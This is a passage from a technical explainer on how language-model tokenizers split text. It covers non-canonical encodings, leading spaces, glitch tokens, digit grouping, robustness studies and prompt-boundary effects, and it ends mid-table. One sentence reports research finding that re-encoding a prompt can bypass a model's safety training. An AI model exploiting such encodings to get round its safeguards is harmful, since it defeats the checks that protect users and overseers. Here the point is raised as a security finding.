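The model has to learn each form separately. Training adjusts an entry's embedding only when that entry occurs, so the less common form of an everyday word may be trained as little as a rare word. For the 5,178 words that are one token in one form and split in the other, the two forms may have no tokens in common. The split form has two pieces in 89 percent of these words and more than two in the other 11 percent, about 570 words.

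How much the duplicates hurt performance is less certain. Land and Meister's English and Russian models predicted text slightly better when special boundary markers replaced them, but their Korean models did not.

Attaching the space to the next word also complicates calculating word probabilities, which psycholinguists use to model how hard a word is for people to read. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler show in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) that the usual method can give probabilities that add up to more than one. Suppose a model gives ␣car a probability of 60 percent and, after ␣car, gives "pet" 20 percent. The usual method multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens, which makes "car" 60 percent and "carpet" 12 percent, for a total of 72 percent. But the 60 percent already includes "carpet", because the space that would mark the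 end of "car" belongs to the next token. The correct figure for "car" is therefore at most 48 percent.

In speech recognition, including the leading space in a word's token distorts timing. *CrisperWhisper* matched Whisper's tokens to the audio and found that a word's measured duration included the pause before it. To separate the two, it removed the leading spaces from the vocabulary and kept the space as its own token.

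### Quotation marks and the starts of lines

The definitions are easiest to test where a word has no ordinary space before it. cl100k's splitting rules are a good basis for this because Llama 3 shares them. The third version of Mistral's tokenizer does too, according to docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the documentation of an independent version of OpenAI's tokenizer library. Qwen2's rules differ only in how they group digits. But *TokDrift*, a study of models that write code, found that even models from one family, such as Llama 3 and Llama 4, often share less than half of their vocabularies. The chunks below are therefore common to several families, but the tokens inside a chunk may differ.

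In the middle of a sentence, an opening quotation mark affects the next word just as a bracket does. The preceding space becomes part of the quotation mark's token, so the word gets its bare form, without a leading space. If a model returns "February" in quotation marks, this is a whitespace-boundary shift by the paper's definition, although the space is still in the text and the bare form is the only one that fits.

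If the model had kept ␣February after the opening quotation mark, the text would have a stray space inside the quotation. A comparison of token IDs would miss this error because the word's ID would be the same as in the original sentence, but it would flag the correct output, where the word has a different ID.

A word that opens a line takes its bare form, whatever form it had in the middle of a sentence, because cl100k never joins a newline to the letters after it. But cl100k does group a run of punctuation with any newlines that follow it, so "rose.↵However" splits into rose | .↵ | However. If the vocabulary has an entry for the full stop and newline together, a model that writes them as two tokens has produced a non-canonical encoding, even though the word itself is correct. "However" often follows a full stop, so in a model with these rules, the paper's newline example could easily involve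 a change to the punctuation token as well. Gemma 3 should behave differently because, according to fs90, its tokenizer matches runs of newlines as separate entries before it merges anything.

Some tokenizers don't use the bare form of a word at the start of a line. *Special tokens and whitespaces*, from the documentation of the Israeli model developer AI21, describes a tokenizer that adds a dummy space at the start of each line. "However" should then have the same ID after a newline as after a space, so replacing the space with a newline would add a token but leave the word's token unchanged. The decoder has to remove the dummy spaces when it joins the tokens' text.

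### Indentation in code

In a news article, a changed space is at worst a typing error. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which statements belong together, so the same change can alter what a program does. This program has an indentation of one space, which Python allows:

```
total = 0
for x in [1, 2, 3]:
 total += x
 print(total)
```

The program prints 1, 3 and 6. If a model copies it and writes "print" without its leading whitespace, the last line moves out of the loop. The program still runs, but it prints only 6. A script that strips whitespace before comparing words would miss this change.

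Most Python code indents with four spaces. The cl100k tokenizer puts the first three in one token and joins the fourth to the word that follows, so an indented line might begin ␣␣␣ | ␣print. If ␣print loses its space, the line is indented by only three spaces. That matches no other indentation level in the program, so the program won't run.

The preceding token can also supply the missing space. If the model writes a token of four spaces followed by the bare "print", the decoded text is unchanged. Whether this split is an artifact depends on the tokenizer. It is non-canonical under cl100k's rules, but it should be canonical in Gemma 3, because that tokenizer matches a whole run of spaces before it begins to merge.

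A newline in place of a space can cause similar problems in languages that ignore indentation. JavaScript ends a statement at a line break after "return". If a newline replaces the space in "return total", the function returns nothing, and JavaScript reports no error.

A tokenizer can remove these differences before the text reaches the model. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects models, distinguishes tokenizers that preserve whitespace from those that turn every tab, newline and run of spaces into a single space. Models that use the second kind often cannot understand code. With such a tokenizer, the program above and the faulty copy that prints only 6 would have the same token IDs.

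## Changes inside a word

The other five kinds on the list leave the space alone and divide the word's letters differently. Ayoobi and colleagues give seven examples:

| Kind | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-word resegmentation | unbelievable | un + bel + ievable |
| Proper-noun ambiguity | Jub + ilee | J + ub + ilee |
| | Dorm + er | D + orm + er |
| Morphological boundary | repaid | re + paid |
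| Acronym split | HIV | H + IV |
| Plural or possessive tail | rights | right + s |
| | Clement + s | C + lements |

All seven are possible because byte-pair encoding keeps the short pieces it merges into longer ones, as *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) points out. Any merged token can therefore also be written as the two pieces that formed it, and those pieces can often be divided again.

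### The five kinds

In intra-word resegmentation, the model outputs a word as several smaller tokens even though its vocabulary has a single token for the whole word. One example splits "unbelievable" (ID 66917) into "un", "bel" and "ievable" (602, 8145, 179086). The last ID is too high for Llama 3, which has 128,256 entries, so the example probably comes from Gemma 3. If Gemma numbers its tokens in merge order, as GPT-2 does, "ievable" was added long after "unbelievable" and wasn't used to build it, so it must have come from other words, such as "achievable". Ayoobi and colleagues think resegmentation misleads the model because the new IDs have different embeddings and the model doesn't treat the pieces as the same word.

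Names are often too rare to have their own vocabulary entry, so the tokenizer already splits them, and the model only moves the boundaries. Ayoobi and colleagues noticed that models often separate the initial capital, as in J|ub|ilee. This split is always possible because the vocabulary contains every individual letter. Ayoobi and colleagues argue that the model treats the changed sequence as a replacement even when the two encodings share tokens, such as "ilee".

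A split at a morphological boundary separates meaningful parts of a word, such as the prefix "re" and the verb "paid" in "repaid". The tokenizer's vocabulary must contain both parts. Each part also occurs in many other words, so Ayoobi and colleagues suggest that the model may take the combination to mean something other than "repaid".

This explanation doesn't account for the space before a word. In running text, the word "paid" is normally tokenized as ␣paid, while the piece in re|paid has no space. *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (2022) criticizes tokenizers for this difference and blames it for poor splits of words with prefixes. A model would learn the bare "paid" mostly from the ends of words like "unpaid" and "prepaid", so it should be less likely to confuse the piece with the independent word.

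Acronyms can be split in different ways because the tokenizer's vocabulary has entries for single capitals and for runs of capitals, such as "IV", which is also a Roman numeral. Ayoobi and colleagues point out that an acronym can stand for several phrases, and think the model treats a new combination of capitals as a meaningful change. But their example, "HIV", has only one common meaning, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain it.

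The last kind concerns the letter s. In "rights" it marks the plural, while in "smooth", which a tokenizer may split into s|mooth, it is only the first letter. According to the paper, both uses share one vocabulary entry, and the model substitutes one use for the other. They can share an entry only where no space precedes "smooth". In the middle of a sentence, the word's first token would be "␣s", which is a separate entry from "s".

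"Clements" doesn't fit the description either. The input is split as Clement|s and the output as C|lements, so the s has joined the letters before it and the initial capital stands alone. That is the pattern Ayoobi and colleagues describe for proper nouns. The s is probably part of a surname, not a plural or possessive ending.

### Equal bytes and the character before the word

The pieces "un", "bel" and "ievable" decode to the same twelve letters as the single token "unbelievable". If the surrounding text is also unchanged, only one of the two encodings can be canonical. The tokenizer produced the input, so the output must be the non-canonical one. Most changes at the edge of a word, however, are context variants.

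This argument fails if the character before the word has changed, because some words are a single token after a space but split without one. Land and Meister compared their English tokenizers' splits with the true boundaries between the meaningful parts of words. With byte-pair encoding, only 8 percent of the test words were single tokens without a leading space. Their scores imply that about 65 percent were single tokens with one, so more than half of the words split only because the space was missing. The share should be smaller in Gemma 3, whose vocabulary is over seven times as large.

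The missing space could also explain why models so often split off the initial capital. A capitalized name usually follows a space, so tokenizer training may produce a token for ␣Dorm but none for "Dorm" without the space. After a bracket, the tokenizer would then have to build the name from smaller pieces, and D|orm|er is a likely result. J|ub|ilee and C|lements could have the same cause. Anyone with the model's tokenizer can check this by encoding "[Dormer]".

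The sampling settings also make non-canonical splits less likely than the temperature of 1.0 alone would suggest. Ayoobi and colleagues limited each draw to the 50 most likely tokens, and then to the smallest group of those that held 90 percent of the probability. If a model gave "Jub" 95 percent, it could not write "J". A non-canonical split could begin only where the model was less certain, which may well happen when the instruction is to replace the word. The model might write "J" as the start of another name and then return to "Jubilee". The encoding would go wrong only at the second token, since "J" is the correct encoding of that letter alone.

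### The list as a classification

One case can belong to several of the five kinds, because the first is named after what the model does and the other four after the sort of word affected. The paper defines intra-word resegmentation as replacing a single token with several, and this definition also fits the paper's examples "repaid", "HIV" and "rights". "Unbelievable" begins with a prefix, so a split after "un" also falls at a morphological boundary. The plural s in "rights" is also a meaningful part of the word, and "Clements" is both a proper noun and a word with a final s.

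The paper gives no rule for choosing between overlapping kinds, though a classification with overlaps can still be useful if it has one. It also doesn't report whether two people sorting the same outputs independently would agree. With these definitions, they would probably disagree often about ordinary cases such as "rights".

The paper also doesn't report how often each kind occurs. All five kinds need at least two tokens on one side, so together they make up at most 27.8 percent of Gemma 3's phantom edits. None of the seven examples has fewer tokens in the output than in the input, although a few of the counted cases do.

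The separate explanations remain untested without data on how often each kind of resegmentation occurs. If models resegment acronyms because acronyms are ambiguous, they should do so more often than with ordinary words of the same length and number of tokens. If they split "repaid" because they process "re" and "paid" as new content, re|paid should appear more often than a meaningless split such as rep|aid, after adjusting for how common the pieces are. A simpler explanation for all five kinds is that the pieces are in the vocabulary and the model sometimes uses them.

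Two questions sort the cases more clearly. Does the output have the same bytes as the input, including the characters around the word? And is the output's encoding canonical in its place? Suppose that a vocabulary contains ␣repaid but no bare "repaid", and that its tokenizer encodes the bare word as re|paid. A model copying "was repaid" could then produce any of these:

- ␣repaid has the same bytes and is canonical, so nothing has changed.
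- ␣re|paid has the same bytes but is non-canonical. The model has departed from its tokenizer.
- [|re|paid has different bytes because of the bracket, but it is canonical. The new split is a context variant.
- [|rep|aid has different bytes and is also non-canonical.

The visible split re|paid is an artifact in the second case and correct in the third. Both would fall under the same kind in Ayoobi and colleagues' list.

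Here are the usual answers for all eight kinds. For the last five, they assume that the character before the word has stayed the same:

| Kind | Same bytes? | Canonical in its place? |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace-boundary shift | No | Yes |
| Whitespace detachment or reattachment | Yes | No |
| Newline substitution | No | Yes |
| Intra-word resegmentation | Yes | No |
| Proper-noun ambiguity | Yes | No |
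| Morphological boundary | Yes | No |
| Acronym split | Yes | No |
| Plural or possessive tail | Yes | No |

Any of the last five can instead be a context variant if a bracket has replaced the space. A whitespace-boundary shift leaves the bytes unchanged when another token supplies the space. If both answers are yes and the token IDs still differ, the input must have been non-canonical, perhaps because a program encoded its parts separately.

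A program can answer both questions, so nobody has to judge whether a word is rare or an ending is meaningful to do the grouping. Researchers can record the type of word separately to check whether names or acronyms really are affected more.

### Glitch tokens

Other tokenizer faults arise even when every token is canonical. Glitch tokens, for example, are vocabulary entries that can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text. Land and Bartolo trace them to developers training the tokenizer and the model separately, often on different text. If an entry is common in the tokenizer's training text but almost absent from the model's, its embedding stays nearly untrained.

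GPT-J, an open model from 2021, uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data. To find under-trained tokens, Land and Bartolo used each model's embeddings to select the most suspicious 2 percent of its vocabulary. They then prompted the model to repeat each selected token, and confirmed the token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 percent. They confirmed 200 in GPT-J, but only 49 and 67 in two sizes of GPT-2. The best-known glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. In most of the models they tested, 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary was under-trained.

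*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, counting a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This definition covers 12 to 20 percent of the vocabulary in ten open models. One example is "fortawesome", a single token that made a model describe a game about building forts. Given "fort awesome", with a space, the model correctly described an icon library.

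Their repair replaces each glitch token with a non-canonical sequence of normal tokens that decodes to the same bytes. For each glitch token, they searched for a sequence that the model handled well, and this repaired 85 percent of the tokens on average. The choice of sequence mattered, since using the two pieces that had formed the token repaired only 38 to 44 percent in the three models they compared. This is the reverse of a phantom edit, because the canonical encoding causes the error and a non-canonical one corrects it.

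### Digit groups and letter counts

A canonical encoding can also cause arithmetic errors. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123|456|7. The token "123" stands for 1,230,000 in this number.

In 123456, the same token stands for only 123,000.

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which left no shorter group of digits at the end. Most of its errors were misalignments, in which the answer matched the sum with one number shifted by one or more digits.

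Grouping is only part of the cause. Gemma 3 encodes each digit separately, and Gemini 2.5 appears to do the same. Neither showed the three-digit pattern, but models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Some developers group digits from the right so that each group always has the same place value, as the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes.

The tokenizer explains less about miscounted letters than people often assume. A model that receives "strawberry" as straw|berry doesn't see separate letters, but it could still learn that the first token contains one r and the second two. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens, so a model could in principle store the counts for every token in its vocabulary and add them up.

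*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on words of 4 to 10 letters. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether a model counted a letter correctly (−0.05 on average). Word length (−0.21) and the letter's true count (−0.31) correlated more strongly. Tokenization had a clearer effect on finding a letter's position. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven, the length of the token containing the letter was the strongest predictor of failure.

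A model can also contain information about letters that doesn't reach its answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained simple classifiers to predict letter counts from the internal states of small open models. The classifiers could recover the counts from the early and middle layers, but components in the last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. The models themselves did little better than chance on a test set where the answers one, two and three were equally common. The classifiers' success doesn't prove that the models use the same information, but it makes a lack of letter information an unlikely explanation for these errors.

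## Whether models read different encodings as the same text

Ayoobi and colleagues suggest that when a model writes un|bel|ievable for "unbelievable", it doesn't treat the pieces as the same word. A more direct test than word replacement is to give the model both encodings as input and compare what it does with them.

A model has tokenization invariance if it behaves the same for every encoding of one string. Ghosh and Jyothi write this as f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂), where f is the model and t₁ and t₂ are any two ID sequences that decode to the same string. The comparison can use the model's answer, its next-token probabilities or its internal state, so a model can be close to invariant by one measure and far from it by another.

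To test whether a model responds the same way to different encodings of a text, experimenters change the prompt's token IDs without changing any of its bytes. Rewording the prompt or adding typos would also change the text, so a different answer could come from either the new text or the new IDs. Experimenters usually leave the system prompt and the special tokens that mark conversation turns in canonical form, so that the model still gets the conversation in its usual format.

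The test doesn't apply to most phantom edits, because their two strings differ by a space. It does cover resegmented words and detached spaces.

### Drawing an encoding at random

Even a short sentence has too many encodings to test them all, so experimenters test a random sample. To make every encoding equally likely, the program picks each token with a probability proportional to the number of ways to encode the text that follows it.

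With the five made-up rules from the first section, "Thing" has seven encodings. Four begin with T and three with Th, so the program picks T first with probability 4/7. Only one of the four encodings that begin with T continues with "hing", so the program picks "hing" next with probability 1/4. T|hing therefore comes up with probability 4/7 × 1/4 = 1/7, as does each of the other six encodings. If the program instead gave every available piece the same chance at each step, T|hing would come up with probability 1/4 and T|h|i|n|g with probability 1/12.

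Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, use the same weights but apply them to each canonical token separately. Their program can leave "hing" whole or divide it further, but it can't move the boundary after the T, so it would never produce Th|ing. Ghosh and Jyothi draw from all the encodings of a string, including those with tokens that cross canonical boundaries.

Both methods are a harsh test, because most encodings of a text split it into small pieces and change the tokens of nearly every longer word. A phantom edit changes the tokens of one word in an article where most other words keep their canonical encoding.

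### How much accuracy survives in English

Zheng and colleagues ran three instruction-tuned models (models with further training to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. They compared canonical prompts with random encodings and with character-level encodings, in which every character is its own token. On average, the models kept the following shares of their canonical scores:

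| Model | Random encoding | Character-level encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

People usually quote the first row, but it is for the best of the three models. OLMo-2 lost over a quarter of its score with random encodings.

These shares also overstate the models' robustness, because some of the benchmarks are multiple choice and a model can score points by guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4 percent to 36.4 percent with character-level prompts. It kept 43 percent of its score but only 19 percent of its lead over guessing. On Winogrande, which has two options per question, Qwen-2.5 scored 46.0 percent with canonical prompts, so it did worse than guessing even before the encoding changed. Its 41.4 percent with random encodings still counts in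 the average as 90 percent of performance kept.

The results suggest that a model can still recognize a word when its token IDs change. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen-2.5 solved 87.3 percent with canonical tokenization and 78.8 percent when each character was a separate token, whereas a model that couldn't recognize the words would have solved almost none.

Zheng and colleagues skipped some of the tokenizer's merges at random to produce intermediate encodings. Models generally retained less of their performance as the encodings got longer, and the negative correlation was significant. Splitting a word into two or three pieces should therefore reduce accuracy less than spelling it out in letters.

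### Tasks on which another encoding works better

Zheng and colleagues looked for tasks where the canonical encoding might be a poor choice for Llama-3.1-8B. They used character-level encodings for the first three tasks below. For arithmetic with ten-digit numbers, they grouped the digits in threes from the right, whereas the model's tokenizer groups them from the left.

| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
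|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words for an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The arithmetic score nearly doubled without any further training. When digits are grouped from the right, the model can add matching groups. This is evidence that digit grouping causes some arithmetic errors, and it is more direct than a comparison of different models because only the encoding of the prompt changed.

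The gain in letter counting is much smaller. Llama-3.1-8B still miscounted the letters in more than a quarter of the words when every letter had its own token, so tokens that combine several letters can't be the main reason for its mistakes.

All four gains also show that the model did not treat every encoding the same way. If it had, no choice of encoding could have improved its answers.

### Repeating a word and spotting a misspelling

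Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of whether a model recognizes a particular word. Zheng and colleagues tested recognition of 500 common English words in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only to continue text, and in the instruction-tuned version.

In the Word Repeat test, the model had to repeat a word given in character-level form, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded with 90.8 percent of the words and the instruction-tuned model with 92.0 percent. In the misspelling test, the model had to pick the misspelled word from a pair that contained a misspelling in canonical form, such as "farme", and a correctly spelled word in character-level form. The base model scored 48.2 percent and the instruction-tuned model 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

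Zheng and colleagues call both of these scores random and conclude that the models recognize the resegmented word but treat it as misspelled. But the instruction-tuned model probably had a slight ability to tell the two apart, since pure guessing would produce its score of 55.8 percent or more only about once in 200 tries if each word gave one question. The conclusion also depends on the models being able to spot misspellings. A model that couldn't do so would score 50 percent too, and Zheng and colleagues give no score for pairs in which both words are canonical.

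Further evidence for their reading comes from base models, which produce text such as "Yoou" and "haviin" when given a character-level prompt, though the text sometimes still fits the question. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it would add misspellings of its own if it processed the prompt as misspelled. Instruction-tuned models answer the same prompts fluently.

To find out why, Zheng and colleagues trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on instructions and responses. With the usual markers between the two, 79 percent of the words in its answers to character-level prompts were common English words. Without the markers, 7 percent were. The model apparently has to learn that the response is a separate turn and needn't copy the style of the prompt.

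Both tests count against the claim that a model takes a resegmented word for a new one, because a model that did so could not return the original word nine times out of ten. A weaker version of the claim may still be true. A model may recognize the word but also notice a difference in its spelling. It could then count a resegmented copy as a changed word, though probably not as the replacement the instruction asked for. The tests also used words fully spelled out in the input, whereas the model writes a phantom edit itself, usually in a few larger pieces.

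### Results in 27 languages

English is an easy case for most tokenizers, because it makes up much of their training text and many of its words have their own tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages, though not every task covers every language. They re-encoded the whole prompt, including the instructions and the answer options, and averaged the random encodings over five draws. Accuracy fell by these percentages of the canonical score:

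| Model | Random encoding | Character-level encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B is in both studies and lost only 12.3 percent with random encodings in English. The tasks and the sampling methods differ, so language can't account for the whole gap. But languages also differ greatly on the same task, with English among the most stable and Basque and Hungarian among the least.

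The two studies disagree about which kind of task suffers most. Zheng and colleagues found that models did better when they could write out an answer than when they had to name an option immediately. They suggest that a model recovers once it has written some canonical text. Ghosh and Jyothi report larger losses on their two written-answer tasks, but the pattern isn't consistent across models. Gemma's 7.9 percent loss on the mathematics problems was among its smallest.

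Larger models were somewhat more robust. On questions about a passage of text, the loss from random encodings was 14.6 percent for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, 12.0 percent with 8 billion and 10.8 percent with 14 billion.

Ghosh and Jyothi link the losses to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical encoding. They used the science questions from a multilingual version of ARC to estimate how fragmentation affects the odds of a correct answer under a non-canonical encoding, controlling for whether the model answered correctly under the canonical one. In English, 0.1 more tokens per word lowered the odds by about 10 percent. The estimate for Chinese was similar, but for Basque and Italian it was only 1 to 2 percent.

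These estimates compare questions within one language, so they don't show that fragmentation explains why one language is affected more than another. Ghosh and Jyothi say they haven't separated fragmentation from other causes, such as the amount of training data in each language.

The languages left out of the main comparison show that the relationship can't hold at the highest levels of fragmentation, because a tokenizer that fragments a language completely leaves only one way to encode a text. Qwen's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a Gujarati sentence typically has only about 13 encodings, compared with about 10^60 under Gemma's tokenizer. Random encodings lowered Qwen's score on the Gujarati science questions only from 54.3 to 52.6 percent, while Gemma's fell from 60.8 to 56.6 percent.

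Longer prompts might also explain part of the loss, since most random encodings use more tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated the science questions with encodings of nearly canonical length, and report that the gap "largely persists". Their canonical scores average 78.3 percent, which matches Qwen3-8B's score in the main experiment. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points with encodings up to 5 percent longer, compared with 6.5 points with unrestricted random encodings, so more than half of the gap disappeared. Length may not be responsible for this difference, because encodings close to the canonical length also tend to change fewer words.

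Ghosh and Jyothi cite work by other researchers showing that alternative encodings of a text can sometimes bypass a model's safety training, so a model's failure to always treat these encodings alike is also a security problem.

### Partial symmetry inside a model

Answers to benchmark questions are a coarse measure, since a model can reach the same answer from two encodings through different computations. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) examined the hidden states of OLMo-2-7B, which are lists of numbers representing what the model has computed about each token after each of its layers. They gave the model programming problems in canonical and random encodings and compared the hidden states of the last token in the prompt.

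In most layers, the difference between the two shrank during training but never disappeared. The model developed this partial symmetry even though its training text contained only canonical encodings. In the final layer, however, the difference grew. Part of this growth may come from the scale of the numbers, since only a rescaling step separates that layer from the one before it. But the final layer determines the model's next token, so a difference there can change the output.

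Ghosh and Jyothi also matched sentences with their translations by comparing final hidden states, and found that alternative encodings made the matches less accurate. If differences between encodings are largest in the final layer, an earlier layer might have given more stable matches.

Jain and colleagues also measured how well a model can use a resegmented text. They showed the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B a Wikipedia passage in a random encoding, told it that the next text was identical, and recorded the probabilities it gave to that text's canonical tokens. Without the resegmented copy, the average surprisal (the negative logarithm of a token's probability) was about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8 percent. With it, the average was about 0.06 nats, or 94 percent.

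The model could hardly have predicted the passage this well without recognizing nearly all of its words. The result also limits how often it would have written non-canonical tokens itself, since the remaining 6 percent includes every other possible error too. The model strongly preferred canonical encodings even though the prompt contained almost none. Zheng and colleagues also observed that models answer resegmented prompts in canonical tokens.

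But the encoding could determine whether a program worked. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, Jain and colleagues gave the model many encodings of each problem and had it choose the most likely token at every step, so that only the encoding could cause different outputs. Random encodings lowered the success rate on average, but they led to correct programs for some problems that the model, even when sampled repeatedly, had failed to solve from the canonical prompt.

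Prompts with typos led to more correct programs than resegmented prompts, although only the typos changed the text. The typos affected only the English description of each problem and at most one letter per token, so they may have been the milder disturbance.

Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness broadly follows a model's general ability, as Zheng and colleagues also found. Gemma 3 only partly fits this pattern. Its performance fell least with random encodings in the 27-language study, but it had one of the larger gaps on HumanEval, where Qwen3-8B had the smallest. A model's robustness in one kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict its robustness in another.

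### How early layers put a word together

A model that has rarely seen "cats" split as ca|ts needs a way to connect the pieces with the word. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) reports that the model assembles the word at the last piece. In the first two layers, attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one. The feed-forward part of the following layers, which works on each token separately, then adds a representation of the whole word, and this representation gradually takes over the last piece's hidden state.

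Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Llama2-7B recognizes words that are split into unusual tokens. They took single-token words, split them at random into two to five pieces, and gave them to the model with the 100 tokens that preceded them in the original text. After each layer, they compared the hidden state of the last piece with the embeddings of all vocabulary entries. In the middle layers, the closest entry was the original word in more than 80 percent of cases, and 93.2 percent of the words matched in at least one layer. When they introduced a typo instead, the match with the correctly spelled word reached only about 40 percent. So even if a resegmented word may resemble a misspelling, the model identified it far more reliably than a word with a real typo.

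The process also works for many words that have no token of their own. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state of such a word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were a single token, and asked the model to repeat the word. The model reproduced 77.4 percent of these words from at least one layer. It could not reproduce the rest from any layer, which may mean that it has no whole-word representation for them. Rare names like those in the phantom edits could well be among them.

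A match between a hidden state and a word doesn't prove that the model uses the word. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They gave models questions tokenized character by character and subtracted from the hidden states the component that corresponds to each recovered word. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this from the early layers onward, but hardly changed when they started in the late layers, apparently because the model had already used the words by then.

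They also blocked attention between letters that belong to the same canonical token. Blocking it from the early layers onward again lowered accuracy, and blocking it in only the first five layers reduced the number of words that appeared in the hidden states. Both results are consistent with the first layers gathering the letters of each token.

Recovering words can't be the whole explanation, though. Yang and colleagues measured what share of a question's canonical tokens they could find in the hidden states of each layer. On ARC-Easy, the best layer and the loss of accuracy compared as follows:

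| Model | Tokens recovered | Loss with character-level prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 35.8 points |

Qwen recovered the fewest tokens and lost the least accuracy. Its hidden states may represent words in a form that this method misses, or it may need to recover fewer words. The timing of recovery also matters, since Llama recovered most of its words only in later layers, where they no longer helped. Yang and colleagues found no single model feature that explains the differences between families.

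If this account is right, it also applies to what a model writes, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one. After writing un|bel|ievable, a model would normally assemble "unbelievable" from its own output, just as it would from a prompt. Ayoobi and colleagues blame the confusion on the different embeddings of the pieces, but the model would only start from those embeddings when assembling the word.

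Smaller models are less reliable at recognizing resegmented words. Within each family, the larger models recovered words earlier and lost less accuracy. With character-level prompts, Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 points on ARC-Easy, while Gemma-2-2B lost 33.7. The Gemma 3 model in Ayoobi and colleagues' detailed count is newer, but at 4 billion parameters it is closer in size to Gemma-2-2B, so it may fail to recognize a resegmented word more often than the larger models do.

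## Spaces at the end of a prompt and before an answer

The models in the previous section could usually read text in an unusual encoding. They do much worse when they must continue a text from a point inside a token. The most common case in English is a prompt that ends in a space, so prompting guides often advise users to delete the final space.

### Why a final space spoils the continuation

In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", once without a space at the end and once with one. The next word should be "one", as in "one-eyed man".

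| End of the prompt | Token that continues the proverb | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | ␣one (530) | 0.98 |
| the␣ | one (505) | 0.0000005 |

With the extra space, GPT-2's most likely continuation began "ills of the world are seen". This happens in four steps:

1. The program encodes the prompt by itself, so a token has to end where the prompt ends. The final space becomes a separate token (220).
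2. The proverb normally continues with ␣one, but the prompt already contains that token's space. To produce the right text, the model has to write the bare form "one".
3. The tokenizer would never encode the finished sentence this way, so the training data has almost no examples of a lone space token followed by a bare common word. GPT-2's splitting rule produces a lone space mainly where a text has several spaces in a row, and a space-prefixed word then follows it.
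4. The model has learned this pattern and gives "one" almost no probability.

Typing the space reduced the probability of "one" by a factor of about two million. The probability should have risen slightly, if anything, because the space rules out only continuations that don't begin with a space, and ␣one already had a probability of 98 percent.

Vieira and colleagues define the prompt-boundary problem by comparing two continuations that begin with the same characters. Moving those characters into the prompt should not change the relative probability of the two continuations. In the example, moving the space changes which of "one" and "ills" is more probable.

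A prompt can also end in the middle of a word. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), Hayase, Liu and colleagues report that OLMo2-1B gives ␣world a probability of 3 percent after "Hello". After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" only 0.05 percent, so adding the first three letters of "world" to the prompt makes the model sixty times less likely to complete the word. The most likely continuation produces "Hello worl,".

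The model may well recognize the unfinished word, but the tokens also carry information about what comes next. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the prompt "natural language processin", which Llama-3.2-1B's tokenizer ends with the two tokens ␣process|in. If a "g" had followed in a training text, the tokenizer would have used the single token ␣processing. The pair ␣process|in is therefore strong evidence that no "g" follows, and the model gives "g" a probability of 0.2 percent.

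The same effect makes a model less likely to split a word differently from its tokenizer. If the tokenizer encodes "unbelievable" as one token but the model has generated "un" instead, the remaining pieces of the word become unlikely.

### How often prompts end inside a token

English prompts are mostly safe if they end with a complete word and no space, because the next token normally begins with a space. Chat systems also avoid most of the problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. The risk is greater when a model continues the user's text, as in code completion.

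It is also greater in languages where words and tokens don't end in the same places. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 是 ("is") and 一个 ("a") can share a token, so a prompt that ends after the complete word 是 ends inside that token. German joins words into compounds, and Qwen3's tokenizer encodes "Eigelb" (egg yolk) as E|igel|b, with no boundary after "Ei" (egg). In Python, "():" can be one token.

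Xu and colleagues measured how many word boundaries fall inside a token in Chinese and German Wikipedia articles. For code, they counted the punctuation characters whose right edge falls inside a token.

| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python |
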